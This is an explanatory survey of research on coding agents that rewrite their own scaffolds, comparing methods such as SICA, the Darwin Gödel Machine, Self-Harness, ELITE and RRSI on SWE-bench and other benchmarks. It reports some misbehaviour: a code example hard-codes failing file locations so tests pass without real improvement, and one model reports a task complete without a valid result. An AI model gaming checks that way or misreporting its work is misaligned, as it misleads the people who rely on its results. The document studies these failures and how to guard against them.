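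SICA ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for difficult reasoning. Over 15 rounds, its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose unevenly from 17% to 51%, with a peak of 53% in round 14. The largest drop was from 44% to 27% in round 13. A bad version did little lasting harm because the next edit started from the best version so far. The run cost about $7,000.

SICA's score on a set of 50 tasks rose from 17% to 53%. Since 53% is the highest of 16 scores on those tasks, luck probably contributed a few points, but it can hardly explain all 36. The agent's starting point explains more of the gain. SICA began with several tools, sub-agents and a second model that monitored its work, but it could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, and it had five minutes per task. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit lowered the first scores and that much of the early gain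 came from faster editing. The agent soon gave itself tools that change only part of a file, and in the ninth round it added one that finds where a function or variable is defined.

Scores on competitive programming problems rose only from 65% to 71%. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, SICA hardly improved. The o3-mini model did well on these questions by itself, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning steps SICA added interrupted the model's own reasoning. They also found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a poor first idea could lead to a series of variations on it.

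### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (May 2025) keeps weak versions as well as strong ones, in case a weak version leads to a better one later. Zhang and colleagues started it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, a shell and an editor that could only show or replace whole files. In outline, the algorithm is:

```python
archive = [(first_agent, score(first_agent))]
for step in range(80):
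    parent = choose_parent(archive)
    proposal = diagnose(failed_run(parent))   # a separate model, o1
    child = parent.edit_own_code(proposal)
    result = score(child)                     # 10 tasks, then up to 200
    if child.can_edit_code():
        archive.append((child, result))
```

The diagnosing model reads the log of a failed attempt, the agent's patch, and the hidden tests that the patch failed. It then describes one general improvement as a GitHub issue, and the parent agent implements it. Showing the hidden tests to this model could have let answers leak into the agent's code, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

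A child can join the archive with any score, as long as it can still edit code. The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5)))

Here *a* is the agent's score and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as an agent that solves 20% and has none. The search therefore favours agents with high scores and few working children.

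The agent's score on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its changes to its scaffold let it view files by line range and edit them by replacing a piece of text. They also let it make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account and have a model choose the best result. People had already built similar features into SWE-agent and Agentless in 2024. OpenHands, a scaffold written by people, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model.

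Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agent, and o3-mini did the exercises. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored nearly the same on both sets, so the search may have selected the final agent partly for luck or a good fit to those 50 exercises.

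Three variants of the system show which parts of the design matter.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent makes every edit, as in ADAS, the agents improve early and then level off. In this variant, 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Both results support the idea that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. Without an archive, one bad change makes every later change harder, and the variant that lacked one gained almost nothing. Returning to the best agent each time, as SICA does, avoids much of that problem, but this approach still scored about ten points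 below the full system on SWE-bench Verified.

A full run on SWE-bench Verified took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The variants in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each, so the full system also had roughly twice the budget. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the Polyglot run, so it is unknown how much the SWE-bench result would vary. The three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

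### Choosing a parent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent good at benchmark tasks will produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this link is weak. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between an agent's score and the best score among its descendants was 0.29 in a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 in a run of SICA.

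Their Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole family. It adds up the tasks that the agent and all its descendants have solved and divides by the number they have attempted. Suppose two agents each have two children, and every agent has attempted 60 tasks:

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 75 of 180 (41.7%) |
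| Agent B | 24 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 93 of 180 (51.7%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would choose A almost twice as often as B, because A has the higher score and both have two children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B, because B's family has the higher success rate. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the family's success rate, then edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is narrower the more tasks the family has attempted. Between these two agents, it would choose B about 97% of the time, and more often late in a run, when the method reduces the randomness.

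The method also decides after every task whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one, so it doesn't run another 50 tasks on an agent that failed its first nine.

The family score had a correlation of 0.78 with the best result among an agent's descendants when agents with more test results counted for more. Without that weighting, the correlation was 0.51, not much higher than SICA's 0.44. On Polyglot, the family score's advantage was large with or without the weighting.

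Wang and colleagues ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA from the same starting agent, which scored 40.0% on the 60 tasks. GPT-5 made the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, though SICA broke down before the halfway point. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its advantage in computing time was clearer, at 517 processor hours compared with 1,231.

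In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the agent started with only a shell and improved from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini. Selection and final scoring used the same tasks, so 61.4% is probably a little high. Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6%, or one task fewer, for SWE-agent with the same model.

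The systems described so far learn from one failed run at a time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel method of choosing parents but adds two kinds of edit that compare runs. In the first, the editing agent sees its own runs on two different tasks, which helps it tell a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. In the second, it sees how an agent from another branch handled the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the editing agent tries to work out what that agent did differently and build the same ability into its own code. Both kinds use existing records, so neither needs extra benchmark runs.

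With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, the new system raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3% with the same number of runs and edits. On Polyglot, the new system raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. The new system scored 93.3% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

Comparison between branches seems to matter most. Without it, the system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so there is no sign that comparing an agent's own runs helps by itself. Without comparison of an agent's own runs, the system scored 79.7%. The full system did far better than either version, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do few repeated runs, and a repeat might change these gaps considerably.

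### Using the full run records

Several methods from 2026 give the agent that edits the scaffold much more than a score or a single log. In Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, a coding agent reads the source code, scores and run records of earlier scaffolds and writes a new one. This agent runs on its own fixed scaffold and improves a different agent, as in ADAS. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, Meta-Harness helped the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 more than Claude Opus 4.6. HyperAgents combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program, and the agent can edit all of it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, cannot change its archive or its rule for choosing parents.

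Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had each model improve its own scaffold in repeated rounds of three stages:

1. **Weakness mining.** The agent attempts one set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by what the test rejected, what the agent did to cause it and what kind of behaviour this was. Two runs that both ran out of time can land in different groups if one was waiting for a download and the other kept repeating a command.
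2. **Proposal.** The model suggests several small changes, each aimed at one group of failures. It can edit only certain parts of the scaffold, such as instructions, tools and limits on repeated actions.
3. **Validation.** The system tests each change on the first set of tasks and on a second set whose records the model never sees. It accepts a change if neither score falls and at least one rises, then merges the accepted changes.

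The starting scaffold had a short prompt and basic tools for files and the shell. The table shows success rates on the second set before and after the scaffold rewrites.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

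Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line jobs, and AppWorld tests them on tasks that involve several simulated apps. Self-Harness calls these tasks "held-out", but they helped decide which changes to accept, so the gains are probably somewhat too high. A change that does nothing would be accepted roughly a quarter of the time, since each score is about as likely to rise as to fall. The results on SWE-bench Verified come from 33 tasks with two attempts each, and GLM-5's gain there is one more successful attempt out of 66. The larger gains are much harder to attribute to luck. Self-Harness does not include a comparison with a scaffold that engineers had already tuned.

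The changes were modest. On Terminal-Bench, the system kept seven in total for MiniMax and Qwen, and five only added sentences to the instructions. For example, it added an instruction for MiniMax to create a first version of the required file as early as possible, and one for Qwen not to repeat a failed command unchanged. An agent that could edit only its prompts could have made most of these changes, so the gains hardly depended on editing source code, although that may allow far more in theory.

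### The same agent as solver and editor

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (September 2026) describes an experiment with fewer restrictions. In eight of the 12 earlier methods it compares, the editor runs on a separate scaffold that never changes. In this experiment, the same model, on the same version of the scaffold, first solves tasks and then edits the code that runs it. Nobody sorts the records or summarises the errors for it.

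The first version of the scaffold was 49 lines of Python, with a few sentences of instructions, a shell tool and a loop that stopped when the model replied without a tool call. It had no limit on the length of a command's output or its running time. Each round used 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, which covered terminal work, bug fixing, office documents, a simulated phone and customer service at a bank.

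The agents could add up to 500 new lines of code in the first round and up to 100 in the fifth. In trial runs without a limit, they had filled their code with rules that each fitted only one task. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold grew to 430 lines after five rounds. The final scaffolds ranged from 221 to 1,086 lines across all the models.

All four models soon added limits on output and running time, along with a way to shorten long histories. Three also added a check that the agent had delivered the required result before it stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol turned this check into a review that starts with an empty conversation and is given only the task and the files. According to its notes, a model that can see its earlier reasoning tends to repeat it. The update prompt listed skills, memory and sub-agents as possible additions, but no model built any of these.

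The table gives average success rates on tasks that played no part in the rounds.

| Model | 49-line start | After five rounds | Product built by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% (Claude Code) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% (Codex) |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each gained about five points. Both gains are statistically significant, and three separate runs with Sol ended within a point of one another. On SWE-bench Pro alone, Sol rose from 51% to 58%, while GLM-5.3 fell from 62% to 61%.

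GPT-5.6 Luna made its scaffold worse because it misread its own records. Its first edit deleted old messages, sometimes including the user's requests, when the history grew long. Runs then took longer because the model lacked information it needed. Luna attributed the longer runs to useless repeated attempts, and over the next three rounds it cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The system accepted any version that ran, so it could not stop these changes.

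Stronger models could make the same kind of mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol went through two more rounds on a new set of tasks, which brought its scaffold to 524 lines and raised its score on tasks with images by ten points. But one new rule made a category of phone tasks impossible, and the score on the phone benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. The round that added the rule included some old tasks as a safeguard, but none from that category.

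### Choosing changes without running benchmarks

Most of these methods are expensive because they test every version. In November 2026, Ren and colleagues described ELITE, a method that runs no benchmark tasks while the agent evolves. In each round, the model reads the agent's source code, proposes seven improvements and implements each in a separate copy of that code. It then compares the seven programs to see which changes work together, overlap or conflict, and writes a new version that combines a compatible set. Automatic checks confirm that this version starts, can call its tools and completes its main steps.

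Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, giving all three DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same simple starting agent. The two older methods used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. The scores are averages over three runs.

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Benchmark runs | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
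| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE scored slightly below the two older methods on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks they had trained on, but above them on two benchmarks that none of the methods had used. The older methods gained 27 and 28 points on SWE-bench Pro but almost nothing on the other benchmarks, which suggests that they had adapted to those 60 tasks. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE was again behind on SWE-bench Pro and ahead on the other two benchmarks.

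Without the automatic checks, the average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, which erased the whole gain. Reading code was also an imperfect substitute for running it. One variant of the system tested all seven versions on 30 tasks and kept the best. In a single run, this variant scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0% on Polyglot.

Both ELITE and the multi-task experiment accept a new version if it works at all, and rely on the model's judgement for everything else. ELITE requires less judgement at a time, because the model compares small changes to one program instead of finding the causes of failure in 60 long records. It is unknown whether this would have kept a weaker model such as Luna from failing.

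After one of the runs ended, Ren and colleagues measured the versions from its first successful round. Six of the seven separate changes each raised the score from 60% to between 77% and 83%, and the combined version scored 81.7%. Four more accepted updates added only five points. It is odd that six different changes each helped so much. They may all have repaired the same basic fault in the starting agent, or the starting score may have been unusually low.

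### What a bare start can tell us

Nearly all these agents began with scaffolds that no developer would use for real work, so a gain of 30 points partly reflects how weak the starting scaffold was. It is more informative to compare the agent with a scaffold that people built for the same purpose and that runs the same model.

| System and model | Tasks | Start | End | Built by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
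| Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified (200) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% (OpenHands) |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench Lite (207 unused) | 34.8% | 40.1% | 39.6% (SWE-agent) |
| Multi-task experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol | Five benchmarks | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% (Codex) |
| Multi-task experiment, GLM-5.3 | Five benchmarks | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% (Claude Code) |

The agents' starting scores differ widely, but each agent finished within about one percentage point of the human-built scaffold. The margins of error are several points, so either kind of scaffold could still be slightly better. SICA loosely fits this pattern. It reached 53% on its 50 tasks, while OpenHands, using the same model, solved 53.0% of the full SWE-bench Verified, apparently without SICA's five-minute limit.

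One explanation is that both people and agents remove the obstacles that keep a model from using its abilities, after which little remains to gain. This would fit Sengupta's point that the fixed model sets a limit. The multi-task experiment provides some direct evidence, since almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time, while the share of wrong answers did not fall. On five further benchmarks, Sol's average rose from 58.5% to 70.9%, almost level with Codex at 71.2%. Most of that gain came from one search benchmark, where the first version crashed on long outputs and the score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four, the average gain was 1.6 points and not statistically significant.

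GLM-5.3 is a partial exception. More than half of its gain came from tasks it had previously finished with a wrong answer, so its new scaffold did more than prevent crashes.

Starting from a minimal scaffold also leaves less room for improvement than it used to. On the five benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 3.9 points higher in Codex than in a 49-line Python scaffold, a difference that was not statistically significant. An agent that starts from a good scaffold may have very little to gain from rewriting it on benchmarks of this kind.

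The best evidence that agents can improve a scaffold people already use comes from a further test of ELITE, which Ren and colleagues started from mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5. After ten rounds, the score on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, a gain of seven tasks. Scores also rose from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot. No benchmark result guided the changes, so selecting versions that happened to score well by luck cannot explain the gains.

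But this was one run on small sets of tasks, and mini-SWE-agent is deliberately minimal. Its starting score on SWE-bench Verified also looks low, since it averaged 76.2% with the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the *AgentSPEX* comparison. The subset may have been harder, or the time and cost limits tighter. If the limits were tighter, some of the gain could come from working better within them. The multi-task experiment used Codex and Claude Code only for comparison, not as starting scaffolds.

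A self-modifying agent that only matches a scaffold built by people could still be useful, because developers release new models every few months and the scaffold that suits one model may not suit the next. At $8 to $45 a run, an agent could adapt its scaffold to each new model for far less than an engineer would cost. The Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 cost in 2025 made this hard to justify. Developers would still have to test the result, since GPT-5.6 Luna's final scaffold passed every automatic check but scored nine points lower than the one it started with.

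## Tests of whether scaffold changes help on new tasks

Passing automatic checks does not show that a change has helped, and a better score on the tasks that prompted it is only weak evidence. In the migration example, the agent could make both failing callers pass by adding their locations to its saved tool:

```python
if old == "get_rows":
    wrap_in_list("billing/report.py", 88)
    wrap_in_list("billing/export.py", 31)
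```

The tool would then pass every test on the 40 callers and be no better at the next migration. Milder overfitting is harder to notice. Self-Harness's gains could partly reflect it, because the held-out tasks influenced the search. Other researchers have tried to distinguish lasting improvement from overfitting by testing changes on tasks that had not influenced those changes.

### Lessons from one session, tested on later issues

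*How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) studied a form of self-modification that needs only an ordinary coding agent. After Claude Code finishes a task, the `/retro` command prompts it to review the session and propose changes to its scaffold, which a person approves or rejects. A typical change adds a line to `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of every session.

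Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, worked on 30 issues from SWE-bench Verified and made 125 proposals. Of these, 101 responded to something that had happened in the session and 19 did not. Eighteen of those 19 recommended linting (automatic checks of code style). Under the `/retro` instructions, a lack of such checks counts as a finding, so the agent proposed them whether or not their absence had caused any trouble. Of 38 proposals for checks that run automatically, only nine could have reported a failure in the agent's environment. Most of the others needed tools that were missing or ran only on commits, which the agent never made.

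Claude Code implemented 24 proposals, and 11 of the resulting changes were suitable for testing on another issue. Treude and Baltes added a twelfth for comparison, a set of style checks they wrote themselves. For each change, they looked for another issue in the same project where the same problem could arise. They ran five sessions with the change and five without it, and counted the sessions in which the agent repeated the action the change was supposed to prevent. They tested one change on two issues, so there were 13 tests in total.

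In five of the 13 tests, the problem almost never came up, even without the change. In another, no session used the added style checks. The other seven are informative:

| Project | What the change added | Sessions repeating the action, without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy | The project's test command | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy | A list of three tests that already fail | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
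| Astropy | A repair for a data file and a script with a stored list of failures | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sphinx | A list of two failing tests | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sphinx | A similar list with stricter instructions | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| SymPy | A list of failures in two packages and a script | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| pytest | A list of three failing tests | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

SymPy, a mathematics library, has its own test command, `bin/test`. Without the change, the agent began every session by trying the more common pytest, which was not installed. The new `CLAUDE.md` listed the right command, and the failed call disappeared from all five sessions. But the file also included an instruction to run the project's style checks before finishing. The agent did so in every session, and the change raised the median time by 77%, from 88 to 156 seconds. Adding only the test command would probably have saved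 a little time, but Treude and Baltes tested only the whole file.

The lists of failing tests address a different kind of repeated work. When a test fails after an edit, the agent has to find out whether the edit caused it, usually by running the same test on the original code. A list of tests that already fail can let the agent skip this step, as it did in one of the Astropy tests. In the Sphinx, SymPy and pytest tests, later sessions ran into failures that were not on the list, so the agent read the list and still had to run the comparison.

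One Sphinx file added work it was meant to save, because its list of failures was incomplete and it included an instruction to treat any unlisted failure as the result of the agent's own edits. On an unrelated Sphinx issue, no session had run a comparison to check whether its edits caused the failures before the file was added. Four of five sessions did so afterward, and the median time rose from 82 to 245 seconds.

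With five sessions in each condition, only the clearest of these results is convincing by itself. If the SymPy instruction had no effect, a split as extreme as five to zero would occur less than 1% of the time. The drop from three to zero in Astropy would occur by chance about 17% of the time, and the extra work on the Sphinx issue just under 5%. Task success never differed by more than one session, which is consistent with anything from a modest gain to a modest loss. Treude and Baltes also chose issues where the targeted problem could arise, so the benefit on an ordinary issue would be smaller.

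They attribute the pattern to the scope of what the agent saved. A test command applies to the whole project, while a list of failures depends on the installed software and on which tests the agent runs. The saved `migrate` tool was also too narrow. Instruction files can still save time. In an earlier experiment that Treude and Baltes cite, Codex's median time on 124 code changes fell from 99 to 70 seconds when it could read each project's instruction file.

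### Writing a useful change and making use of it

Claude Code read the added instructions in nearly every informative session, but a weaker model might not have. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to write useful changes from the ability to benefit from them. In the experiment, one model works through a series of tasks in batches. After each batch, either the same model or a different one reads the records and updates the scaffold. Each task is scored only once, using the scaffold from before that task's record was available, so no score can rise because the scaffold contains that task's answer.

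The experiment covered seven models and three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (500 requests that need tools from real MCP servers) and SkillsBench (86 tasks in areas such as data analysis and audio). On SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench, the writing model could change only skills, written procedures that the agent can load when needed. On MCP-Atlas, it could also change the system prompt and add to the agent's memory. The tools and the agent loop stayed fixed.

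To compare how well models write scaffold changes, Lin and colleagues had all seven models write changes for the same three agents. Depending on which model wrote the changes, the average gain ranged from 5.9 to 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.6 to 3.6 on MCP-Atlas, and from 0.7 to 3.8 on SkillsBench. A model's strength did not predict how useful its changes were. Qwen3-235B wrote the most useful changes for SWE-bench Verified but the least useful for MCP-Atlas, and Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, wrote the most useful changes for SkillsBench.

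One SkillsBench task, which required the agent to count events in a data stream, suggests why. Claude Opus 4.6 left out a filter and scored 0.67. It scored 1.0 with a skill written by either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus 4.6, and both skills set out the same five steps. Once a record shows what went wrong, writing down the fix may not require a very capable model.

The benefit from such changes varied much more. The table gives each model's score on SWE-bench Verified without changes, followed by its largest gain with any of three writers.

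| Model solving the tasks | SWE-bench Verified before | Gain | Gain on MCP-Atlas | Gain on SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-strength models benefit most. The strongest models already solve many of the tasks, so they have less to gain. Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve but improved little. The pattern is clear on SWE-bench Verified, weaker on MCP-Atlas and hard to see on SkillsBench, where a single task changes the score by more than a point.

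These gains are also somewhat too high, because each is the best of three results and partly reflects luck. Haiku's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.4 points with one writer's changes but fell slightly with the other two.

Weak models failed to benefit partly because they often didn't load the skill. Qwen3-32B loaded one in 25% of its SkillsBench runs and GPT-OSS-120B in 45%, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. In one run, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the request to load it in a longer message with its analysis and plan. The scaffold accepted such requests only on their own, so the skill never loaded. A scaffold that accepted requests within longer messages could have prevented this failure without a better model.

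In other runs, the agent loaded the skill but did not follow it. A language model judged that Qwen3-32B followed a loaded skill 14% of the time and Opus 4.6 76% of the time. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them in 35% of those runs. In one task, the agent had to turn essays into an audiobook, and the skill listed other speech programs to try if the first one failed. Qwen3-32B got an error at the first step, never tried the alternatives, and eventually reported the task as complete without a valid result. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence to skills fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus 4.6's fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

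Lin and colleagues advise developers to spend their money on the model that solves the tasks rather than the one that writes the changes. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B using changes from its best writing model scored 35 points below Opus 4.6 using changes from its worst. This advice probably holds for written procedures, which an agent can ignore if they are poor. It is less safe when the writing model can edit the scaffold's code, since a mistake there affects every task, as it did with GPT-5.6 Luna.

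Scaffolds can matter a lot even when the difference between writers is small. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model shifted them by 29.4.

### Restraints on what a search may keep

A search that tests many changes on the same tasks tends to keep some that help only on those tasks. In *RRSI* (regularized recursive self-improvement), Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain carried over to other tasks and tried to increase that share. In statistics, regularization means constraining a model so that it captures general patterns in the data instead of accidental ones.

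In the clearest comparison, Xia and colleagues tested RRSI against four earlier methods. Each method started from the same scaffold, used the same model (Claude Opus 4.8) and evolved the scaffold on the same 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark. The researchers then ran each finished scaffold, unchanged, on three other benchmarks of professional work.

| Method | Tasks used for evolution | Three other benchmarks (average) |
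|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 |

All four earlier methods raised the score on the legal tasks used in the evolution. They also gained between 1.6 and 2.3 points on 40 further legal tasks that were not used in it, about as much as RRSI, so their changes did help with new tasks of the same kind. The changes did not help with different work, where none of the four methods gained more than a point.

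None of the earlier methods wrote task names into its scaffold, so a search for obvious cheating would have found nothing. Meta-Harness added 730 words of instructions that began by explaining how the benchmark graded answers. TTHE added about 8,500 words, about 1,000 of which applied only to documents with tracked changes. The agent had to process all this text on every task, including those without such documents.

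RRSI lets the search edit any part of the scaffold but limits how it proposes and accepts changes. The first limit is on the number of separate edits in one proposal. In round *t* of *T* it is, before rounding,

b_t = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2

In the coding run, the limit on edits per proposal fell from four to one over 20 rounds. Early proposals could combine several ideas, while a late proposal tested only one, so its effect was clear. The system also records every edit it has tested, the reason for it, and its effect on score and cost, so that the model does not keep proposing ideas that have already failed. If three rounds pass without progress, one of the next two proposals must change a part of the scaffold that the search has not yet tried changing.

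Before any test, a critic (another copy of Opus 4.8) reads the changed code and rejects anything that names particular tasks, values or answers. It would have rejected the two hard-coded file locations in the migration tool. Little evidence shows how much this check contributes. In the coding run, the critic examined 38 proposals and rejected one, because the edit changed a different component from the one declared.

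The remaining proposals have to pass two numerical tests. To find out how much scores vary by chance, Xia and colleagues ran the unchanged scaffold repeatedly. In the coding run this variation was three passes out of 178 attempts, and a new version could not fall further than that below the best score so far. A version that improved by more than the noise also had to keep its use of tokens within a limit:

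growth in tokens ≤ 10% + 25% × (additional attempts passed)

A version that gained seven attempts, for example, could use up to 185% more tokens. A version whose gain was within the noise had to save tokens or introduce a new kind of component, such as a memory or a sub-agent. In the first round, two proposals each added a reminder to check the work before finishing and advice on long-running commands. The system kept the one that gained 3.9 points and rejected the other, which gained 1.7 points, within the noise, and used 26% more tokens.

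Finally, if edits to a part of the scaffold have produced no gain over the last four or five rounds, the system tells the model to remove that part. In the office run, RRSI accepted only four of the 32 proposals it tested. Those four made the agent reread its finished document and check for gaps, such as a figure from the sources that was missing from all its files.

Xia and colleagues removed these limits in groups to see what each group contributed.

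| Version | Tasks used for evolution | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Search without any limits | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Without limits on proposals | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Without limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| All limits | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The limits on acceptance account for most of the token savings. Removing them raised token use by 48%, compared with 11% for removing the limits on proposals. Both sets of limits improved results on other benchmarks but slightly lowered the score on the tasks used for evolution, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the search without limits.

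For coding, RRSI evolved a scaffold on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the score rose 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench, from 64.6% to 78.7%, but only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, from 76.8% to 79.0%. With Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points. The largest gain on any benchmark not used for evolution was 4.7 points, on a set of office tasks called JobBench.

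These gains are modest, but they do not depend on one lucky search. Xia and colleagues repeated each main run from the beginning, and every benchmark improved both times. In the second run, scores rose by 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified with Opus 4.8 and by 5.3 on JobBench. The researchers report no repeats for the four earlier methods, whose scores differ so little from the starting scaffold's that a second run might change their order.

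The office scaffold used 55% more tokens than the one it started from, which could still explain part of the improvement. It cannot explain all of it, because the search without limits used even more tokens and gained almost nothing elsewhere.

Xia and colleagues also tested a finished scaffold, evolved with Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It raised that model's Terminal-Bench score from 11.2% to 14.6%. The scaffold had been evolved on the same tasks, so this does not show that it would help a new model with new tasks.

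### Benchmarks for the ability to improve a scaffold

Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well models build and improve scaffolds. *HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a creation stage, in which a model builds a working scaffold, and an evolution stage, in which it improves one. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts every model from the same scaffold, a loop with a shell and a way to submit an answer. Nine models each tried to improve it for the same solver, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours, and could study the solver's work on 160 tasks. The final scores come from 448 other tasks.

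The tasks cover web search, office work and general jobs such as handling email, but not coding. Huang and colleagues first ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 different scaffolds. They favoured tasks on which better scaffolds tended to score higher and dropped nearly all the others. This selection makes differences between the nine models easier to detect, but also makes the gains larger than they would be on an ordinary mix of tasks.

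| Model improving the scaffold | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting scaffold) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
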